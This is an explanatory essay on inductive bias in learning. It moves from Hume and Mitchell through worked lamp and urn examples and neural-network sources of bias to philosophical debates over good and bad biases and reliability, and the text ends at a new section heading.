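# Reliable and Unreliable Inductive Biases, and Whether They Can Be Corrected

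## What an inductive bias is and why every learner needs one

An inductive bias is anything that leads a learner to choose one generalization over another when the data fit both. The learner can be a person, an animal or a computer program. A toddler who hears a spaniel called "dog" and then uses the word for a poodle but not for a brown sofa has an inductive bias. A program that fits a straight line to scattered points has one too. The term comes from machine learning. Every learner needs an inductive bias, but the same bias can lead to the truth in one setting and away from it in another, so people who study learning ask how far to trust a given bias and what it would take to repair it.

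Hume raised the underlying problem in 1748, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. Bread had nourished him in the past, and he asked what justified expecting the same of the next loaf. Logic alone does not justify it, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience does not either, since anyone who argues that the future will resemble the past because it always has is assuming the point in question. Hume did not want people to stop drawing such inferences. He thought that custom, or habit, leads people from old cases to new ones where argument cannot. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* surveys later replies, which range from claimed solutions to acceptance that there is none.

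Anyone who builds a learning program faces a more specific form of Hume's problem, because a program can't follow the instruction "expect more of the same" until it is told in what respect new cases will be the same. In a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the cases already observed. Gordon and desJardins (1995) later started from that definition in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*. Mitchell imagined a program that accepts every generalization that fits its data and has no ground for favouring any of them. For a new case, some of those generalizations give one answer and some give the other, so the program has no basis for choosing an answer. He concluded that such a program would classify new cases no better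 than one that stored its training cases and looked them up. The thesis introduction *Induction, Inductive Biases, and Infusing Knowledge into Learned Representations* (2020) reproduces the passage.

### Five observations, eight rules

A lamp has three switches, each off (0) or on (1), which gives eight possible settings. A learner watches five of them and records whether the lamp is dark (0) or lit (1): 000→0, 001→0, 110→1, 101→1, 011→0. The lamp could be dark or lit at each of the remaining settings, 010, 100 and 111, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete rules fit the observations. The table lists these rules with their predictions. The second column gives each rule's length, which is the fewest mentions of switches needed to write it with "and", "or" and "not".

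| The lamp is lit when... | Length | 010 | 100 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first switch is on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the first is on, and the second or third is on | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the first is on, and the other two are not both on | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the first is on, or the second is on and the third off | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the first is on (if the third is on); the second is on (if the third is off) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
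| the third is off (if the second is on); the first is on (if the second is off) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the first is on, and exactly one of the other two is on | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the second is on and the third off, or the first and third are on and the second off | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every prediction column holds four 0s and four 1s. A learner with no bias can only weight the eight rules equally, so it gets a tie on all three unseen settings. Five observations have cut the possible rules from 256 to 8, but the learner still can't predict the output for 100 any better than it could at the start. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that finite data are always consistent with many hypotheses that disagree about new cases.

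A learner that prefers the shortest rule that fits picks "the first switch is on" and predicts a lit lamp at 100. If the second and third switches connect to nothing, this prediction and the other two are right. But if the first is a master switch and the lamp also needs the second or the third, the true rule is the one in the second row, the lamp stays dark at 100, and the learner is wrong. The learner has the same five observations and the same preference in both cases.

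If the true rule is the one in the last row, the shortest rule does even worse. It fails on all three unseen settings, while a coin would get half of them right on average. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias* makes the general point that a mistaken inductive bias leaves a learner worse off than no bias at all. If all eight rules are equally likely to be true, the preference for short rules does exactly as well as the coin on average. The no-free-lunch theorems prove a general version of this, but Gordon and desJardins note that the theorems still allow one learner to beat another on the problems that actually come up.

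### Restrictions and preferences

A learner could also have arrived at "the first switch is on" because it can only represent conjunctions, rules of the form "this switch is on and that one is off". The lamp was lit at both 110 and 101, so no conjunction that fits can mention the second or third switch. This leaves only the first of the eight rules in the table.

This is a restriction bias, which excludes some hypotheses altogether. The preference for short rules is a preference bias, which ranks hypotheses without excluding any. The two learners make the same predictions until someone sets the switches to 100 and the lamp stays dark. The restricted learner then has no rule left. The other learner drops the rules that predicted a lit lamp and adopts the shortest remaining one, "the first is on, and the second or third is on", which is the true rule in the master-switch world.

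Researchers use different terms for these biases. Dietterich and Kong's *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* uses the terms absolute and relative bias, while Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which fixes the hypotheses a learner can express, from procedural bias, which fixes the order in which it goes through them. Decision trees, which classify a case by asking a series of questions about its features, provide a standard example of a preference. A tree can represent any yes/no function, as the textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* explains, but the usual programs favour small trees. They also build the tree from the top down, one question at a time, so the result depends on how they search as well as on size.

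In lecture notes, Riddle (1999) calls a preference bias more desirable than a restriction bias. The lamp example shows why one might think so, since a learner can't find the truth if a restriction excludes it. But a smaller set of hypotheses takes less time to search, and dropping features loses nothing if the designer knows they are irrelevant. Gordon and desJardins weigh this saving against the risk of discarding a feature that matters. Many learners combine both kinds of bias.

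Mitchell's later textbook gave a second definition, which *Inductive Bias* repeats, of a learner's bias as the set of assumptions that one must add to the data for the learner's predictions to follow logically. For the restricted learner, adding "the true rule is a conjunction" to the five observations logically implies that the lamp is lit at 100. When a bias is a matter of degree, it's more natural to write it as a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses before seeing the data. A restriction is then a prior that gives some hypotheses zero probability, which no amount of evidence can raise. A preference is a prior that gives every hypothesis some probability, but gives some hypotheses more than others.

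For the lamp, let a rule of length *n* have weight 1/2ⁿ, so that each further mention of a switch halves the weight. The weights of the eight surviving rules add up to 17/16, and those of the four that predict a lit lamp at 100 add up to 13/16, so the learner gives a lit lamp a probability of 13/17, or about 76%. The master-switch rule starts with a probability of about 12%, which rises to exactly one half if the lamp is dark at 100.

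Priors also explain how the same evidence can push two learners in opposite directions. In an example from *Inductive Bias*, three balls are drawn without replacement from an urn of ten, and all three are red. Someone who knows that the urn began with five red and five white balls gives the next ball a 2/7 probability of being red. Someone who thinks that each ball was made red with the same unknown probability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, says 4/5. Before the first draw, both would have said 1/2. A third observer, who knows that each ball had an independent 1/4 chance of being red, says 1/4 before and after the draws, because on that prior the drawn balls give no information about the rest.

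### Other things people call bias

In statistics, bias is the systematic part of an estimator's error. Dietterich and Kong define it by a thought experiment: train the same learner on a great many samples of the same size, average all the resulting hypotheses, and measure how far the average lies from the truth. A program that fits straight lines to data from a sine wave will miss every bump, whichever sample it happens to get. Its liking for straight lines is an inductive bias, and the misses at the bumps are statistical bias. Had the truth been a straight line, the program would have had the same inductive bias and no statistical bias. (The rest of a learner's average error, apart from noise in the data, is scatter from sample to sample, which a strong inductive bias tends to reduce.)

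In psychology, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from an ideal procedure, such as the rules of probability. Many writers use the term as a synonym for error, though *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) points out that it often refers to a shortcut that helps under uncertainty. Bias can also mean prejudice in the moral sense, the unfair treatment of people based on the group they belong to.

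Waters and Honenberger try to bring all of these under the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of bias as the violation of a symmetry standard. The definition suits inductive bias rather well, because the five observations fit all eight lamp rules equally well, and a learner that picks one breaks the tie. Whether it picked a good rule is a separate question, and so is whether the choice is fair. A loan-scoring program might rely on postcodes because they were the simplest predictor in its records. This inductive bias could lead to unfair treatment, which someone could object to even if the predictions were accurate.

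### Where a neural network gets its bias

Much of the recent evidence about inductive bias comes from neural networks, the kind of program behind current chatbots and image recognizers. A network is a long formula made of small units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The output goes to other units, and the last ones give the network's answer. Designers choose the network's architecture, which is how many units there are, which feed which, and what arithmetic they do. Training then sets the weights.

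Training usually begins from random weights. The training program runs the network on some of the training cases and computes the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. For each weight it then works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

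Here η (eta) sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the program repeats it thousands or millions of times. There are many optimizers, which are the exact rules for turning slopes into steps.

Large networks face the lamp problem on a much larger scale. They can approximate practically any function, but so can histograms. For that reason, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls it misleading to cite this ability as the reason networks work, as people often do. A learner that can represent every function faces the same tied vote as the unbiased learner, unless something else favours some functions over others.

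Some of a learner's inductive bias comes from its architecture. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, applies the same weights to every small patch of a picture. This builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Recurrent layers, which process their input one step at a time, build in an assumption about sequence.

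The starting weights matter as well. *Deep lifts* (2026) reviews early evidence that randomly drawn weights for a fixed architecture produce some functions far more often than others, so the architecture and random start together amount to a prior over functions. Training can preserve, transform or erase that prior, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much of it survives. Engineers can also train the starting weights so that the network learns new tasks quickly. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) reports experiments of this kind and suggests that the geometry around the learned starting point makes some rules easier to reach, which "may partly" account for the bias.

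A third source of inductive bias is the optimizer. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, and a network's loss typically has many low points, so two optimizers can finish at different ones. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that optimizers differ in the kind of solution they reach as well as in speed, and that designers should exploit this. Weight decay, a related device, penalizes large weights during training. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) describes its effect as equivalent to that of a bell-shaped prior centred on zero for each weight.

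Mitchell's definition separates bias from consistency with the data, so the data for the task at hand count as evidence. But engineers now commonly use pretraining, in which they train a network on one large body of data and then reuse its weights as the starting point for another task. Whatever the first body of data left in the weights is bias with respect to the second task.

Researchers dispute how much each source contributes, and *Deep lifts* lists several studies that compare architecture with optimizer. There is wider agreement that preferences matter more than restrictions. Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends "soft inductive biases", which combine a very flexible set of hypotheses with a preference among those that fit the data equally well. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate over language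 models and linguistics, makes a similar argument about large networks. Two of the critics, Rawski and Heinz, had objected that every learner has a hard limit because it can consider only a fixed class of computable hypotheses. That is true but explains little, since the lamp learner with all 256 rules available also has a fixed class, and that class alone determines none of its predictions.

### Reliability and correctability

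An environment is the range of cases on which someone tests a learner's conclusions, together with how often each case occurs. The reliability of a bias is how often, or how nearly, it leads to true conclusions in a stated environment, and the word has no definite meaning without one. In the master-switch world, the rule "the first switch is on" fails only at the setting 100. If people leave the switches at that setting 1% of the time, the rule is right 99% of the time. If they do so half the time, it is right only half the time.

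Dietterich and Kong's experiments show the same dependence in a working program. C4.5, a widely used decision-tree learner, splits cases on one feature at a time, so on a plot of two features it draws boundaries parallel to the axes. It misclassified 17 test points on average on a problem whose true boundaries were also parallel to the axes. On another problem, with six classes and slanted boundaries, it misclassified 2,834, and 1,788 of those errors were systematic. Errors rose to 4,476 when the experimenters forced smaller trees on this second problem by requiring at least 25 training cases at the end of every branch.

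A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a learner trained on and those it handles later. It can make a reliable bias unreliable even though the learner itself hasn't changed. Someone who trained the lamp learner in a house where nobody used setting 100 would have found no errors, and would have had no warning that the learner would fail when a new tenant used that setting.

A bias is correctable to the extent that one can remove the errors it causes. There are three ways to do this, and an example from Gordon and desJardins shows clearly how they differ. A learner has to work out which blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube, which stays put, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. Shape determines whether a block is stable, but this learner favours size and colour, so it concludes that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones aren't.

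More data of the same kind would not help here, because a thousand more blue cubes and red spheres would all fit the mistaken rule. In other cases it can help a good deal. As Dietterich and Kong gave C4.5 larger samples of the slanted problem, its systematic errors fell because it grew larger trees.

Different data can also help. A single small blue sphere refutes the colour rule, and a learner that merely preferred colour can then turn to shape. But someone has to think of supplying the blue sphere, which requires some suspicion of what the learner has got wrong.

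If the learner cannot represent shape, it cannot resolve the contradiction that the blue sphere creates. The learner itself has to change, in this case by adding shape to the features it can use. Gordon and desJardins describe programs that make such changes themselves during learning, which they call shifting bias. They concede that such a program is another bias, one level up, so Mitchell's argument still applies to it. For a neural network, changing the learner means changing the architecture, the starting weights or the optimizer. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) names these as the places to build in a desired bias, but says that matching an architecture or a training method to a given body of data is still largely trial and error.

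## Philosophical arguments over good and bad biases

Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs some bias, but not that any particular bias deserves trust. Philosophers who have tried to separate good biases from bad ones disagree even about whether a bias is a fault by definition.

### Bias as a way of breaking ties

Louise Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, compares biases in human thought to a bent coin, which lands on one face more often than the other. A stage magician can use the coin to delight an audience, but it does harm when someone bets with it against people who assume it is fair. Antony thinks biases are likewise neither good nor bad in themselves, and that people need them because the evidence that reaches any one person is tiny compared with what that person comes to know. She calls the ideal of thinking without bias "Dragnet objectivity", after the television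 detective who wanted only the facts, and in her view someone who achieved it would end up knowing less than everyone else.

Antony takes the argument from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held that people bridge the gap between evidence and theory with assumptions that do not come from experience, such as a preference for simple hypotheses and an inborn sense of which things resemble each other. Noam Chomsky similarly argued that children must bring some constraints of their own to learning grammar, because they master a language by about the age of four even though the speech they hear is compatible with many grammars.

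Gabbrielle Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends the general theory behind this, the functional account. On this account, a bias is anything that leads a learner to a single best guess when the evidence leaves several conclusions open, whatever the bias is made of. She imagines a woman called Mary who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. The first evaluator rejects her because he believes, and has written books arguing, that women are worse at abstract thought. The second sincerely professes equality but feels that Mary is somehow less suitable. The third is a computer program that learned from the records of past students with successful careers, most of them men. All three go from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable", so Johnson says they have the same bias, although only the first holds it as a belief.

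Johnson names Mitchell's work as perhaps the closest ancestor of this account, which she also uses to explain why social biases are so hard to correct. Someone might treat men as dangerous because he has seen many armed men in films, or because he believes that men share a dangerous nature. Removing one of these causes can leave the other intact, and he will then behave much as before. Johnson suggests that counterexamples would weaken the learned association, while argument would work better on the belief. She cites meta-analyses to show that social bias is hard to change, but her pairing of remedies with types of bias is a proposal that follows from her theory and would need testing.

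### Bias as a departure from a norm

Thomas Kelly, in *Bias* (2022), defends the main rival, the norm-theoretic account. On this account, a bias in the pejorative sense is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, which can be moral, practical or epistemic (about what to believe). For example, judges are biased if they convict members of one ethnic group on weaker evidence, but not if their mistakes are random. Kelly also allows a non-pejorative sense for things like coins and dice, which can depart systematically from some standard but don't deserve blame for it.

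This account explains why people so rarely agree about who is biased. Calling someone biased means accusing them of breaking a norm, and people generally base that accusation on norms they themselves accept. The account also explains the "bias blind spot", the tendency to find bias in others but not in oneself, because people who examine their own opinions usually find them consistent with their own norms.

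The definition seems too broad, though. Johnson points out that someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a norm, but nobody would call this a bias. A review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who misunderstands a rule. Whenever a defender slides into an attacker's path, he calls a foul on the attacker, when the rules make it a foul on the defender. He makes this mistake every time and equally often against both teams, but he sounds incompetent rather than biased. The reviewer says the same of people who regularly commit a logical fallacy, such as inferring "A" from "if A then B" and "B".

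Kelly anticipates examples of this kind. He answers that he is offering an explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a loose everyday concept with a sharper one, and that an explication may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer replies that counting errors of logic as biases is a serious departure from ordinary usage. I would find a different defence more persuasive, one based on Kelly's own remarks on symmetry.

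He holds that the clearest cases of bias violate a symmetry standard, a requirement to treat like cases alike. The referee meets that standard because he treats the two teams alike.

Symmetry is a difficult standard to apply because like cases sometimes have to be treated differently. Kelly's example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves unless it picks one. A lamp learner that always breaks its tie in the same direction also violates a symmetry standard, but that is not a flaw.

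Even a bias in the pejorative sense can be the right choice overall. Public Discourse (2023) describes a referee whose family will be murdered unless he fixes the deciding game of the NBA finals. His calls are biased, but morality and reason both require him to make them. A pejorative bias therefore counts against an act but does not settle whether the person should have done it.

### Objections and replies

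Johnson's main objection to the norm-theoretic account is that some biases are good. For example, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above. This assumption helps people see correctly, and it is hard to name a genuine norm that it breaks. Kelly can classify such cases under his non-pejorative sense of "bias", but Selim Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that the word has such a sense.

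Kelly uses the distinction both to defend his account against counterexamples and to answer the sceptic, who asks how anyone can know that the whole world is not an illusion. Berker argues that it fails for both purposes. Kelly concedes that people are biased against the sceptic's hypothesis, and argues in *Bias, Knowledge, Skepticism, and Disagreement* that biased believers can sometimes have knowledge, even if their bias guarantees that they would have believed the same thing had it been false.

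Kelly replied to both critics in *In Defense of Bias* (2025). Against Berker, he denies that every non-evaluative use of "bias" is a misuse, explains what he takes non-pejorative biases to be, and defends the possibility of biased knowledge. Against Johnson, he defends his own account and argues that many of the clearest cases of bias don't involve underdetermination.

That last argument is a serious problem for the functional account. A father might read thirty school essays and rank his daughter's first, although it is plainly one of the weakest. The evidence was enough to rule out that ranking, but he disregarded it. Johnson admits that confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and status quo bias fit her account awkwardly for this reason. She suggests that they may have evolved from capacities that did resolve underdetermination, but concedes that establishing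 which problems those capacities evolved to solve would be hard.

This dispute matters much less for inductive bias. The functional account fits Mitchell's definition almost by construction, and the father's bias is mostly not inductive bias. If Berker is right about the ordinary meaning of "bias", then "inductive bias" is a poorly chosen technical term. But the boundary between the two kinds of bias blurs when observations can be wrong. A learner that prefers simple rules may treat a single conflicting observation as a recording error and dismiss it. Whether this is sensible tie-breaking or a refusal to accept evidence depends on how common such errors are.

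### The bias paradox

If every learner is biased, it is unclear why calling a learner biased is a criticism. Antony calls this the bias paradox, which she first encountered in feminist philosophy. From the 1980s, feminist scholars showed how men's dominance of various fields had distorted those fields' doctrines and methods. Some also attacked the ideal of impartiality, arguing that everyone knows the world from a particular position. But if nobody can be impartial and nobody should try, it is hard to see what was wrong with the men's partiality.

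Antony argues that bad biases are sound ones operating in the wrong environment. She says we can't tell good biases from bad ones by their origin, since both may come from the same dispositions of mind.

Her main example is essentialism, the assumption that members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are and explains their behavior. Researchers think it is innate because the psychologist Susan Gelman and others have found it in very young children. Small changes in wording can trigger it. In one experiment, Gelman and Heyman told some children that Rosie "is a carrot-eater" and others that Rosie eats carrots whenever she can. The first group was much more likely to expect other people introduced in the same way to eat carrots.

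Adults essentialize too. They accept the sentence "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only a tiny fraction of ticks carry the bacterium. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that they accept it because the property is striking and dangerous. People who think ticks share a nature readily suppose that any tick has the potential to carry the disease. The sentence is false of most ticks, but believing it does little harm and encourages people to check their legs after a walk.

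The same habit does a great deal of harm when people apply it to a religious or ethnic group they see as alien. A few members do something terrible, and others conclude that the whole group is disposed to do it. Antony cites American attitudes to Muslims after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and points out that the perpetrators of politically motivated violence in the United States have disproportionately been white, male and not Muslim. People don't reason this way about their own groups, where they notice how much individuals differ.

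I think the example supports a weaker conclusion than Antony draws from it.

Johnson's simpler diagnosis is that a bias encoding a theory about a category is justified only when the theory is true, and that essentialist theories are rarely true of social groups. On this reading, a false assumption about people explains the fault, without having to blame the environment of those who hold it.

Antony has a better case for blaming the environment when the generalization is accurate. She thinks "most women value family over career" is probably true, but because of unjust conditions, such as workplaces that force women and not men to choose. Offering it to explain why elite universities employ few women scientists suggests that women are like this by nature. Johnson adds a fourth evaluator to Mary's story, who looks only at test scores and never learns the applicants' gender. If unequal access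 to test preparation explains women's lower scores, she thinks one could argue that his method is also biased. More accurate prediction would not remove the problem in either case, since the predictions are accurate partly because of the injustice.

### Whether any bias is bad in itself

Antony's explanation risks excusing every bias, because for any way of breaking a tie, one can describe a world in which it gives the right answer. A lamp learner that preferred the longest rule would be wrong in most houses, but it would do well in a house with unusual enough wiring. The fact that a bias would have worked somewhere else therefore doesn't justify it unless there is also some reason to expect that kind of environment.

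Antony makes one exception, for what she calls biases of interest, which favour a conclusion because someone wants it to be true. She argues that a preference for simplicity is justified only if it leads to successful theories, whereas nothing about the world constrains what someone wishes, so a wished-for conclusion is true only by accident. Her examples include tobacco companies that pay for research on smoking, and the Ohio official who oversaw the 2004 election while serving as honorary co-chair of George W. Bush's campaign in the state. She would correct such biases by including people with different interests in an inquiry, so that no single interest controls it. This remedy applies to the community and may leave each member as biased as before.

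A bias can also be bad in itself, if some alternative does better whatever the world is like. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% probability that a lamp is lit and a 60% probability that it is dark, which add up to 130%. The squared error of each forecast is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what doesn't). If the lamp is lit, the total error is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. If it is dark, the total is 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65. Forecasts of 55% and 45% would have had total errors of 0.405 and 0.605, which are lower in both cases. But this is a fault in how the forecaster distributes confidence, and it doesn't favour one generalization over another. Preferences between generalizations that fit the data are much harder to condemn in this way, because each generalization is right in some environment.

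### Biases as beliefs

Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* (2007) argues that inductive biases are good or bad in the way that beliefs are true or false. "All swans are the same colour" is a good assumption if they are, and a poor one otherwise. A bias in the form of a prior is good to the extent that it puts probability on the sequences of observations that actually occur. Because the probabilities of all possible sequences must add up to 1, assigning more to one sequence reduces the total left for the others.

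For example, the table gives the probabilities that three priors assign to two possible results of the first three draws from the urn of ten balls.

| Prior | Red, red, red | Red, white, red |
|---|---|---|
| The urn holds five red and five white balls | 1/12 (8.3%) | 5/36 (13.9%) |
| Each ball was made red with the same unknown probability, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1/4 (25%) | 1/12 (8.3%) |
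| Each ball's colour was settled by a separate fair coin toss | 1/8 (12.5%) | 1/8 (12.5%) |

Yudkowsky uses the coin-toss prior, under which the draws never change the predictions, to illustrate a mind without inductive bias. Each of the other two priors predicts better than this one on one result and worse on the other. If the balls come out red, red, red, the person who was sure of an even split would have done better with no inductive bias.

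Yudkowsky and Antony agree more than their wording suggests. A belief is true or false of some part of the world, so "this bias is a false belief about social groups" and "this bias is in the wrong environment" can describe the same failure. They differ over what to repair. Antony wants to change the social conditions people learn in, while one would normally correct a false belief in the believer.

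The comparison with beliefs has a limit, because a false assumption sometimes improves predictions. Someone who fits a line to five noisy measurements of a slightly curved relationship will often predict better than someone who fits a flexible curve, because the flexible curve also fits the noise. Yudkowsky considers statistical bias always bad in itself, but he allows that one can accept some of it to avoid something worse. Waters and Honenberger take the same view of the tradeoff between systematic error and scatter. They argue that systematic error is beneficial only as a means of reducing scatter, because anyone would prefer a model with the same low scatter and less systematic error.

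### Sorting by asymmetry and stage

Waters and Honenberger hope to give developers of AI systems something more practical than a single criterion. They define bias as the violation of a symmetry standard and distinguish three types by what fails to match. An error bias is a mismatch between a model and the thing it represents. An inequality bias is unequal treatment of people, data points or hypotheses. A process bias is a difference between how a system works and some ideal procedure, such as the rules of probability. They class inductive bias as both an inequality bias and a process bias, since it favours some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well.

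They then ask at which stage of development each kind appears, and whether it is necessary, good or bad at that stage. The table below summarizes their answers. A dash means they don't think the label naturally applies there.

| Kind of bias | Choosing a model | Data | Training and predicting | Outputs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive bias | Necessary in some regard | – | Necessary in some regard | Necessary in some regard | Good or bad |
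| Error bias | – | Mostly bad | – | Mostly bad | – |
| Unequal shares between groups | – | Good or bad; usually necessary | Good or bad; usually necessary | Good or bad | Good or bad |
| Unequal accuracy or error rates between groups | – | – | – | Usually bad; usually necessary in some regard | Usually bad; usually necessary in some regard |
| Cognitive biases and heuristics | Mostly bad | – | Mostly bad | – | Mostly bad |
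| Statistical bias in exchange for less scatter | Mostly bad, sometimes good | – | Mostly bad, sometimes good | Mostly bad, sometimes good | Mostly bad, sometimes good |

A bias can be usually bad and also usually necessary because, except in rare circumstances, no system can satisfy all the common measures of fairness at once. Almost every system is therefore unfair by some measure.

The row for inductive bias is less informative than it looks. "Necessary in some regard" means that a system must have some inductive bias at that stage, and Waters and Honenberger add that a specific one, in a specific direction, may be quite bad. (Their text also calls inductive bias almost always necessary in use, where their table has only "good or bad".) They advise accepting that some inductive bias is unavoidable and choosing the one that best serves accuracy, fairness and the system's other goals. For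 example, they consider it potentially good to choose a model because one expects it to be more accurate, and potentially bad to choose it only because it is familiar or easy to use. But whether the first choice is good depends on the reason for expecting accuracy, which the classification doesn't include.

### Reliability as the test

Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni look for that reason in a method's reliability. They summarize their book *Reliable Reasoning* in *Special Issue III* (2009), a symposium in the journal *Abstracta*. They argue against the idea that people can justify their methods of inference only by reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting methods and beliefs to one another until they no longer conflict. Harman and Kulkarni accept that people do this, but say there is considerable evidence that the results are fragile and unreliable. They would rather ask how likely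 a method's conclusions are to be correct. They add that reflective equilibrium itself seems to require an answer, since it is hard to be at peace with a method that one can't believe to be reliable.

They draw on statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well rules that fit past data work on new cases. The theory assumes that an unknown probability distribution governs which cases turn up and how their features relate to the right answers. The best possible rule for that distribution is called the Bayes rule. A learner has a set of candidate rules and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on its data. If the set contains every possible rule, the learner faces the same tie as in the lamp example, but if the set is suitably limited, then with enough data the learner will very probably pick a rule nearly as good as the best one in the set.

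But Harman and Kulkarni point out that the best rule in the set may be much worse than the Bayes rule. The guarantee covers how well a learner will do given its restriction bias. It doesn't cover whether the restriction was a good one, which depends on the world.

The statistician Glenn Shafer, a critic in the same symposium, objects to the assumption that past and future cases come from one unchanging distribution. Leibniz raised the same objection to Jacob Bernoulli, who told him in 1703 that if the younger of two people had outlived the older 1,000 times and died first 500 times, one could safely conclude that the younger was twice as likely to survive. Leibniz answered that new diseases attack mankind, and that no number of past deaths limits what nature may do next. Shafer adds that tests generally show that the order of the cases matters in the data sets used to compare learning programs,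 so researchers routinely shuffle the cases first. Shuffling makes the assumption hold in the comparison, but doesn't make it hold where people later use the program.

A different objection, from a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for justified belief. The reviewer imagines Truenorth, a man with an inborn sense of direction that he knows nothing about. His friends blindfold him, spin him round and ask him to point north, and he gets it right ten times out of ten, without hearing the results. The reviewer argues that even if Truenorth believes he is pointing north, he doesn't know it, because from his own point of view he is guessing. Conversely, a person trapped in a perfect simulation could reason impeccably from the evidence and be wrong about nearly everything.

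This is a good objection to reliability as an account of what makes a believer rational, but a weaker one to using reliability to sort good biases from bad. Friends who have watched Truenorth point north ten times have an excellent reason to follow him out of a forest, whether or not he is entitled to trust his own sense of direction. An engineer who tests a neural network can have the same kind of reason to rely on its biases.

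### The generality problem

Anyone who scores a bias by its reliability has to decide which cases to count. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it is a standard objection to theories on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Every inference is an instance of many processes, some broad and some narrow, which can have very different success rates.

Suppose a woman in a harbour town expects things to stay as they are. One wet day, she wrongly predicts that the next day will also be wet. She has kept a record of her weather predictions over a 360-day year. She also recorded 240 predictions about whether the tide would be in or out six hours later, which she made on the same principle and mostly got wrong.

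| Description of the bias and its environment | Predictions | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting no change, in weather and tides | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Expecting no change in the weather, all year | 360 | 288 | 80% |
| Expecting no change in the weather, in the summer half of the year | 180 | 171 | 95% |
| Expecting no change in the weather, on wet summer days | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Expecting no change in the weather, on that Tuesday | 1 | 0 | 0% |

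All five rows accurately describe what she did on Tuesday, and nothing in the record determines which one gives the reliability of her bias. One could also invent a description that picks out only her successes, much as Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue" to make strange generalizations fit the evidence.

Her purpose alone can't settle which row she should use. If she is planning a picnic for Wednesday, she knows that it is summer and that it is raining, so the fourth row seems the most relevant. But that row covers only ten cases, and a method with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 81% could easily have produced five correct predictions out of ten. The 95% in the third row is based on far more cases, but nearly all of them were unlike Tuesday. She has to judge which differences between days matter, which is an inductive problem of the same kind as the one she started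 with. If she states the environment, other people can see her choice and dispute it, but she still needs a bias to make it.

The problem also affects Antony's claim about essentialism, because whether essentialism is a good bias in bad circumstances or simply a bad bias depends on how broadly we describe it. If we describe it as the expectation that members of a category share a hidden nature, it covers ticks, gold and tigers as well as people, and it seems to be a useful habit that people sometimes misapply. But the narrower expectation that members of an unfamiliar religion share a hidden nature is unreliable in almost every case where people use it.

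### Rare but grave errors

A success rate also counts all errors equally. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys has objected that a reliable algorithm can still make rare but very serious mistakes. For example, two programs that read medical scans might each be wrong about 10 patients in 10,000. One mistakenly sends healthy people for a second scan, while the other misses tumours. Both are 99.9% reliable, but missing a tumour does much more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan.

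The objection targets computational reliabilism, the view that people may justifiably believe the output of an algorithm they can't inspect if the algorithm is reliable. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek developed the view for computer simulations. They judge a program's reliability by its success rate, but also by checks against its specification and against measurements, tests of whether its results hold when the assumptions change, the record of similar programs, and expert judgment.

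This gives computational reliabilists an answer. Reliability never meant infallibility, and a doctor can be justified in believing that a scan is clear while also thinking that a mistake would be serious enough to call for a second look. Whether to believe an output and whether to act on it are separate questions, and the seriousness of an error bears mainly on the second. The answer is reasonable, but it means that a reliability score alone can't settle whether a bias is safe to use, because that also depends on how much harm its errors would do.

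The other kinds of evidence matter most when grave errors are rare, because a success rate is then a poor way to detect them. If a program misses a tumour once in 10,000 scans, a test on 3,000 scans has about a 74% chance of showing no such error. A radiologist who suspects that the program overlooks tumours near the edge of the image can test it on a hundred scans with tumours there.

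## What theorems say about the reliability of a bias

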